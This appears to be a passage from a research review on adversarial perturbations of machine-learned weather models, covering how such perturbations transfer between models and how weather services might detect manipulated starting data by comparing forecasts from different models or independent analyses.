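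Newer models that produce ensembles have sharper small-scale features, but their errors do not necessarily grow realistically. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with the IFS ensemble for the same June 2021 date and concluded that the learned models struggle to reproduce rapid small-scale growth. In features about 400 km wide, however, only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with differences small enough to test this, and those differences did not grow as expected. GenCast, the ensemble version of AIFS and FourCastNet 3 started with differences that were already about as large as they could get. Their winds were also unrealistic because none of the three moved energy from small features to larger ones as the IFS did.

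### The same kind of change in several learned models

Learned models also differ from each other in how they respond to much larger noise. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added independent noise at every grid point, as large as each variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Aurora also produced realistic weather when it started from a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic patterns, while GraphCast and AIFS were severely disrupted.

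But removing noise does not restore the original forecast. In the models that Lehmann and colleagues followed most closely, the difference between the noisy and clean forecasts shrank at first, then grew as the two developed different weather. The noise was also far larger than any plausible attack, so the experiment tests stability more than sensitivity to small changes.

Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied smoother perturbations to FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, using two kinds of random pattern and two kinds of "bred vector". A bred vector is made by running a model with and without a disturbance, scaling down the difference between the forecasts, and using that difference as the disturbance in the next run. Repeating this process favours fast-growing patterns.

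The kind of perturbation explained 30–50% of the variation in ensemble spread on day one for most variables, but its influence then faded. It explained less than 10% of the variation in forecast error, which depended mostly on the model. The pattern of an attack could still matter more than this suggests, because none of the four kinds of perturbation targeted a particular forecast, and forecast error reflects a model's ordinary accuracy as well as its response to the perturbation. Almeida and colleagues also bred the vectors separately in each model. Running FuXi from GraphCast's bred vectors would have tested transfer more directly.

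In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tested whether learned models adjust the wind when someone corrects only the temperature. They let each model run freely for 30 days, until its forecast had little resemblance to the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures with ERA5 values every six hours. The error in the east–west wind, averaged over all heights, fell by 38.6% in Aurora but only 18.0% in SFNO. The gap was widest near the equator, where the error about 5.5 km up fell by around 52% in Aurora and 6% in SFNO.

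GraphCast responded less consistently. The temperature corrections made its winds at that height worse near the equator and better at higher latitudes. When Diggikar and colleagues corrected all 37 levels, GraphCast became unstable and produced a wind of almost 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. Leaving the top 11 levels uncorrected prevented this.

These corrections were large and repeated, and each model had drifted to a different state before they began, so the percentages are not transfer ratios. But they suggest that a perturbation that relies on temperature to change the wind could have quite different effects in Aurora and SFNO, even though both were trained on ERA5.

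### Damping noise does not stop an optimised perturbation

A model can shrink almost every small change and still be very sensitive to a few. Suppose a forecast has 1,000 independent patterns of change. It shrinks 999 of them to a tenth of their size and makes the other ten times larger. A random perturbation of size 1 contains a little of every pattern, so its typical size at the end is

√[(999 × 0.1² + 1 × 10²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.33

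The random perturbation shrinks to a third of its size during the forecast, but an optimised perturbation can consist entirely of the growing pattern and end up ten times larger. Winkler and Denhard found a similar contrast between noise and the fastest-growing patterns in Pangu-Weather. Resistance to random noise is therefore not evidence that a model can resist an attack.

A physics-based model may amplify fine detail that a learned model ignores. If a perturbation found by searching on a learned model contains such detail, it could set off rapid growth in thunderstorms in a fine-grid physics-based model. The two forecasts would then differ greatly, but not necessarily in the way the attacker intended.

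The difference could also prevent transfer from a physics-based model to a learned one. If a search on a 2.5 km version of ICON relied on changes inside individual thunderstorms, most of the perturbation would disappear on Pangu-Weather's 28 km grid. A broad perturbation is more likely to transfer in either direction, which is one reason to smooth the gradient, as Pu and colleagues did with FuXi. Corrections computed on the 1° version of GraphCast are necessarily broad. Vonich and Hakim note that this version cannot represent smaller weather processes, so their findings about predictability apply only to large weather systems.

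### Measuring transfer by scale and precision

A transfer test should report how the perturbation grows at different spatial scales. Suppose the difference between the altered and unaltered forecasts has 10 units of energy after a day in both GraphCast and the IFS, so the transfer ratio for total energy is 1. If features wider than 1,000 km contain all 10 units in GraphCast but only 4 in the IFS, the ratio at those scales is 0.4. The other 6 units in the IFS may be growth that any small perturbation would have caused. A control run with a random perturbation would show whether they are.

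The scale below which forecasts become unrealistically smooth also differs between models. In Selz and Craig's experiments, SFNO had too little wind energy even in features 2,000 km wide, while GenCast's wind energy remained realistic down to about 300 km. A perturbation with most of its detail between those scales might have little effect in SFNO simply because the model smooths it away.

The altered and unaltered forecasts should use the same processor, number format and time step, and in GenCast the same random noise. The experimenter should also run each unaltered forecast twice. If the two runs differ, that difference is the smallest effect the test can detect, so a perturbation whose effect is no larger has not measurably transferred.

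## Comparing several models to detect manipulated starting data

If an adversarial perturbation changes one model's forecast more than another's, a weather service might detect it by running both models and looking for unusual disagreement. The service would first measure how much the two forecasts normally differ for each region, season and lead time, then raise an alarm when they differed by far more. There seems to be no published test of this method against an attack on a weather model, but the transfer experiments suggest when it could work.

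### Why checking the data may not be enough

Weather services already screen incoming observations with fixed rules. These check whether a reading agrees with its neighbours and with earlier readings, and whether it is reasonably close to the best estimate so far. They are meant to catch ordinary errors, such as those from faulty instruments. Imgrund and colleagues consider the rules too crude to detect perturbations as small as theirs, so they tried a more sensitive statistical test.

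The test looks for extra noise. If the ordinary error in the analysis has variance σ² and the attacker adds independent noise with variance ε², the total variance is σ² + ε². A chi-square test checks whether the measured variance exceeds σ² by more than chance would explain. Imgrund and colleagues made the defender's job easier by assuming that σ² never changes and that the defender knows it exactly. They used the smallest perturbations that would produce extreme weather in GenCast's forecasts. The test detected about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. Against two older kinds of attack, which need larger perturbations, it detected more than 95% for wind and rain.

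A rough calculation shows why the rates are so low. A variance estimated from n independent values is typically off by a fraction √(2/n), or about 0.55% for the 65,160 points of the 1° grid. Attacks on extreme wind forecasts needed an average noise increase of 0.08%. On the more generous reading of the size limit, this raises the variance by 0.16%, less than a third of the chance variation in a single weather variable. Even a threshold that flags 5% of clean data would catch only about 9% of such attacks. Combining many variables would help, but the values are correlated and the true σ² changes from day to day.

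Imgrund and colleagues think searching for physical inconsistencies might work better, because their attack does not have to keep wind, temperature and pressure consistent. But real measurements also deviate slightly from the physical relationships between these variables, and extreme weather looks anomalous by definition.

The attacks are much easier to see in the forecast than in the starting data. If a second model did not respond to the largest attacks on wind, the two forecasts would differ by about 30 metres per second on average.

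### How much an attack could change unnoticed

Let E be the attack's effect on model A's forecast and r the transfer ratio, so that model B's forecast changes by rE. If the two forecasts would otherwise have agreed, they now differ by (1 − r)E. If the alarm goes off at a difference of T, an attacker can change A's forecast by up to

T / (1 − r)

without triggering it. Suppose T is 6 metres per second. With no transfer, the attacker can add just under 6 metres per second to the forecast wind. At a ratio of 0.5, roughly what the attacks on GenCast achieved in GraphCast, the limit rises to 12, and at 0.9 it is 60. The attacker gains further room if the forecasts already differ in a convenient direction. If A would have forecast 4 metres per second less wind than B, the attack can close that gap before it opens a new one.

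Comparing models limits the size of an attack, but the limit is of little use when the attack transfers strongly between them. A forecaster who compared FuXi and WRF after the starting data for Typhoon Chanthu were perturbed would have seen them agree on a false track to the west.

The average difference between two global maps hardly changes when a hurricane forecast moves by a few hundred kilometres, so the service would also need to compare local wind, rain and storm positions. Some attacks would show up in only one of these.

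### Comparing models or comparing analyses

A service can look for disagreement by running different models from one analysis, but this exposes a perturbation only to the extent that the models respond to it differently. It can also run one model from analyses that different centres have produced independently. If only one of those analyses contains the falsified data, the forecasts diverge even if the perturbation would have worked equally well in every model.

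| Situation | Different models, one analysis | One model, independent analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works in only one model | forecasts diverge | forecasts diverge if the service runs that model |
| Attack works equally in all models | no warning | forecasts diverge |
| Every analysis contains the falsified observations | depends on transfer, as above | little or no warning |
| No attack, but the models have different faults | possible false alarm | no false alarm from this cause |
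| No attack, but the analyses differ | no false alarm from this cause | possible false alarm |

The WP-MIP archive allows both kinds of comparison because it includes forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis and forecasts started from each centre's own. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that the effect of changing the analysis is still largely unstudied for learned and hybrid models.

The main weakness of comparing analyses, shown in the third row of the table, is that weather services share observations. By Imgrund and colleagues' count, the satellites that ECMWF uses include 49 from US agencies, 14 from European ones and 3 from Chinese ones. Falsified data from one satellite could affect the analyses of several centres at once. Each centre weights the data differently, so the resulting perturbations would not be identical. An attack fitted closely to one centre's system might therefore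 lose some of its effect in another's, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

A weather service could get around this by producing a second analysis without some of the data. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that military and space operations should rely only on trusted sources, with some loss of accuracy. A weather service could instead keep all its data for the main forecast and run a second forecast from trusted sources as a check. The check forecast would be less accurate, though, and would normally differ more from the main one than if it used all the data. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) mentions growing evidence that learned models lose at least as much skill as physics-based ones when observations become scarcer.

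Leaving out one satellite at a time would be more precise. If a satellite supplies only about 1% of the information, removing it should normally change the forecast very little, so a large change would be suspicious. But with about 100 satellites, this would take about 100 extra analyses for every forecast. The service would also have to leave each satellite out of several successive analyses, because each analysis starts from a short forecast that contains the satellite's earlier data. This method is probably more practical as a follow-up to an alarm than as a routine check.

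### The case against relying on physics-based checks

Imgrund and colleagues considered a defence in which a service checks a learned model against a physics-based one whenever the learned model forecasts extreme weather. They concluded that this would not be adequate, because an attacker who hides a storm leaves no extreme forecast to trigger the check. A storm that only the learned model predicts also does not prove an attack, since learned models can predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

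The first objection applies only if the service checks selectively. ECMWF already runs both the IFS and the AIFS routinely, so it could compare every pair of forecasts with little extra effort. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, GenCast no longer predicted rain on the coast. If the IFS had still predicted heavy rain there, the difference between the two forecasts would have been as visible as one caused by an invented storm.

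The second objection is correct, but even an alarm that proves nothing gives the service a reason to inspect the data. Staff could use an adjoint to find which observations most influenced the disputed part of the forecast, then rerun the analysis without them. If the disagreement disappeared when they removed one satellite's readings, they would have good reason to examine those readings. They might find a broken instrument instead of an attack, which would also be useful to know.

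Forecasts go out on a fixed schedule, but a careful inspection can take hours or days. By then, someone who only wants to move an electricity price for an afternoon may have succeeded. Attacks on disaster warnings are slower. As Imgrund and colleagues point out, services keep issuing new forecasts, so the attacker has to maintain the deception until people act on it. That gives the defender several chances to notice, and a sudden jump between successive forecasts for the same day would be another warning sign. However, the attacker could spread smaller changes over several analyses, which may be harder to detect.

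### How many alarms would be real

Real attacks are presumably very rare, so most alarms would be false even with a good detector. Suppose that one forecast in 10,000 is under attack, that the comparison detects 90% of attacks, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean forecasts. Out of a million forecasts:

- 100 are under attack, and 90 of these trigger an alarm
- 999,900 are clean, and 9,999 of these trigger an alarm

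Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about one in 112, indicate an actual attack.

The workload could still be manageable. A service that issues four forecasts a day would have to inspect about 15 false alarms a year and would face one attack roughly every seven years. However, after investigating a hundred false alarms, staff may check the next alarm less carefully.

False alarms become more common if the service monitors many regions separately. With 100 regions, a 1% false-alarm rate in each, and alarms that occur independently, 63% of clean forecasts would trigger at least one alarm. To bring that back to 1%, the service would have to set each region's threshold so high that only one in 10,000 clean forecasts exceeds it. Collecting 10,000 forecasts would take about seven years at four a day, and the higher threshold would miss more attacks.

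A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same 90% detection and 1% false-alarm rates, about 45% of double alarms would be real, although requiring both alarms would catch only 81% of attacks. A third weather model is unlikely to provide that independence, because a storm that is hard to forecast tends to make all the models disagree. Leaving out suspect observations is a better second check, because uncertain weather alone would not make the disagreement depend on one satellite's data.

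None of the three input figures comes from measurement. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper written for ECMWF, reports that nobody has observed an attack of this kind on an operational system, so there is no way to estimate how common such attacks are. Researchers could more easily obtain the other two figures by computing attacks on GraphCast for several hundred past dates, running a second model from the same altered data, and counting the alarms with and without the attack.

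### What counts as normal disagreement

Ordinary forecast failures give a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, examined about 640 daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. They counted a forecast as a "bust" if its Z500 pattern for day six had a correlation below 40% with the real one. The IFS had 6 busts over Europe, 14 over North America and 12 over East Asia, or about 1% to 2% of forecasts in each region. The AIFS had about half as many. At least 15 of the IFS's 32 busts must therefore have occurred when the AIFS had none, and at least some of these would have looked like an attack on one of the models.

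Two days ahead, forecasts differ much less, so a large disagreement is more informative. Attacks on longer forecasts would be harder to spot.

The WP-MIP results published so far compare each model with analyses of the real weather, not with other models. Two models with equally large errors may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. If each has a typical error e and their errors have a correlation ρ, the two forecasts typically differ by

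e √(2(1 − ρ))

Garg and colleagues estimated how much of the forecast error is common to ten learned models. If all ten have equally large errors, their results imply an average correlation between the models' errors of about 0.44 at day one and 0.58 around day eight. Two learned models then typically differ from each other by 1.05e at day one and 0.92e around day eight, where e is the typical error of either model. An attack stands out only if it makes the models disagree by much more than that.

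WP-MIP's archive, which held 42 sets of forecasts from 11 institutions by July 2026, would allow a direct calculation. But each set covers only 122 dates in one year, about 30 per season, which is too few to estimate a threshold that clean forecasts exceed 1% of the time. A weather service would do better with several years of its own daily forecasts.

The results show which differences between models a service should correct for before it looks for anything unusual. Most of the learned models cool, while most of the physics-based ones keep a steady temperature bias. The models also differ in storm strength. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that the AIFS predicted tropical cyclone tracks well but made the storms too weak. A service that did not allow for this would raise an alarm for every strong cyclone.

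The normal disagreement between models also varies by location. For rainfall in Africa, Nath and colleagues found that learned models were consistently better than the IFS in wet regions, while the IFS was better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid represents mountains more accurately. The tropics may be especially difficult to monitor. Imgrund and colleagues needed less noise to fabricate extreme weather near the equator than farther away. The AIFS also had its clearest advantage over the IFS in the tropics, so the two probably differ more there even without an attack.

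Each upgrade changes the baseline. ECMWF (2026) expects that most new versions of the IFS will require a new version of the AIFS, because the analysis changes, and that the AIFS may also change between IFS upgrades. The service would have to rerun both new models on past dates before interpreting their disagreements.

### How independent the models are

A comparison works best with models that do not share weaknesses, but most learned models share much of their training data, and even NOAA's model was trained partly on ECMWF's analyses. Five of the six learned models in WP-MIP also use a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh. The ten physics-based models differ much more in how they divide up the globe and solve the equations. The German weather service's learned model has separate training data, so it would add more to a comparison than another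 descendant of GraphCast.

Even very different network designs can share a fault. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that many kinds of learned models lack the butterfly effect, both those that give a single forecast and those that use random draws. A service that picked five models for their different designs might therefore still find that they respond to some perturbations in the same way.

Mahendran and colleagues argue that using more models could restrict an attacker, who would need a perturbation that affects all or most of them. In some cases, no such perturbation may be small enough to pass for noise. This seems right, but the attacker can account for the comparison, for example with a gated search like Vonich and Hakim's. A service might keep one model secret so that an attacker cannot test against it, but a perturbation that works on several public models may well work on the secret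 one too.

They also consider attacks on physics-based models infeasible because the search would take too much computation. That may be true if the search runs entirely in a physics-based model, but an attacker could search in a learned model instead, as Pu and colleagues did with FuXi. It is still unknown whether a perturbation small enough to go undetected would also work against a physics-based model.

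### Physics-based forecasts that follow learned ones

The IFS is the most obvious check on the AIFS, but ECMWF is developing a version of it that follows a learned forecast. Polichtchouk and colleagues first run a version of the AIFS for ten days. They then run the IFS from the same analysis and keep pulling its large-scale weather towards the learned forecast, a method called spectral nudging. At every time step they add the term

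−(X_IFS − X_AIFS) / τ

to the equations for temperature (adjusted for humidity) and for the rotation of the wind. The time scale τ is 12 hours. The nudging reaches full strength after about 12 hours and affects only patterns wider than 2,000 km in the lower atmosphere, below the stratosphere.

If nothing else acted on the forecast, full-strength nudging would reduce a difference between the models to 37% of its original size after 12 hours and to 5% after 36. But the IFS's own physics continually counteracts the nudging. When Polichtchouk and colleagues deliberately made the IFS worse by changing how it represents thunderstorms, nudging only halved the damage to its upper-level winds and temperatures.

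The nudging moves a hurricane only indirectly, by changing the broad winds that steer it, because a hurricane is much narrower than 2,000 km. Even so, it reduced the average track error by up to 50 km. If an attack diverted a storm in the AIFS by changing those winds, the nudged IFS would probably divert it as well, even if the ordinary IFS would not have responded to the attack. The two forecasts would then agree because the nudged IFS had followed the AIFS.

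Weather services have good reasons to adopt nudging, which extended the IFS's useful forecasts by 12 to 18 hours outside the tropics and by up to a day and a half within them, using 13% more computing time. WP-MIP includes similar hybrids from Canada and the UK Met Office. The Met Office's hybrid is nudged toward an earlier version of ECMWF's learned model, so comparing the British and European hybrids would mean comparing two forecasts guided by closely related models. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to ensembles by nudging each IFS forecast toward a different learned forecast. Nath and colleagues expect such systems to blur the distinction between physics-based and learned models once they become operational.

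The simplest remedy is to keep running an ordinary IFS forecast alongside the nudged one. Polichtchouk and colleagues recommend continuing to test changes to the IFS without nudging, so ECMWF will need the ordinary version anyway. The hybrid could provide part of the comparison, because it calculates the difference between the two models at every time step. A forecasting service could record the size of the nudging correction and raise an alarm when it is unusually large.

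### What weather services do now

ECMWF has most of what it would need to compare models. Its learned model, the AIFS, became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and receives new starting data every six hours. It runs alongside the physics-based IFS. In *Newsletter No 187* (2026), the centre says it aims to combine the strengths of both approaches rather than replace physics-based modelling. Since the two systems start from the same analysis, comparing them would reveal only attacks that affect them differently.

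Until May 2026, ECMWF also ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet. It said the runs were for verification and comparison with the AIFS, and did not mention security. Ending them removed four potential checks for manipulated starting data, although other organisations can still run the models.

NOAA also runs learned models alongside its physics-based ones and combines their forecasts in a hybrid ensemble, but combining them does not by itself detect manipulation. If an attack moved a storm only in the learned forecasts, the ensemble would show two possible tracks, which a forecaster could easily mistake for ordinary uncertainty. To detect the attack, NOAA would have to compare the learned and physics-based forecasts before combining them.

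No weather service appears to use disagreement between models as a security check. The white paper for ECMWF comes closest to proposing one. It recommends continuous monitoring of the starting data, including tests for unusual statistical patterns and physical plausibility. It also recommends that a service's own testers stage attacks to find weaknesses. It mentions using several models only briefly and does not propose thresholds or report an experiment. Employees of the IT company Eviden wrote the paper, and it does not represent ECMWF's views.

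Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying the large-scale use of learned models unless weather services can fully trust their data. Several services have since begun using the models at large scale, and concern about the data has grown. In April 2026 the French weather service told police it suspected tampering with its sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes sudden rises of 4 °C and 5 °C on two evenings. The readings decided bets on the day's highest temperature.

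*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article by four scientists, one of whom works on the AIFS at ECMWF, starts from that case. They think existing checks can usually catch tampering at a single station but would struggle with small, coordinated changes at many stations. They call for continuous monitoring of stations, protection at every stage of forecasting, human oversight, and better communication between the organisations that handle the data. They do not suggest comparing forecasts from different models. Such a comparison would not have helped at the airport, where the suspected aim was to win a bet on the reading itself and one station would hardly have affected a global forecast. Comparing the reading with nearby stations, or with a short forecast for the airport, would have been a better check.
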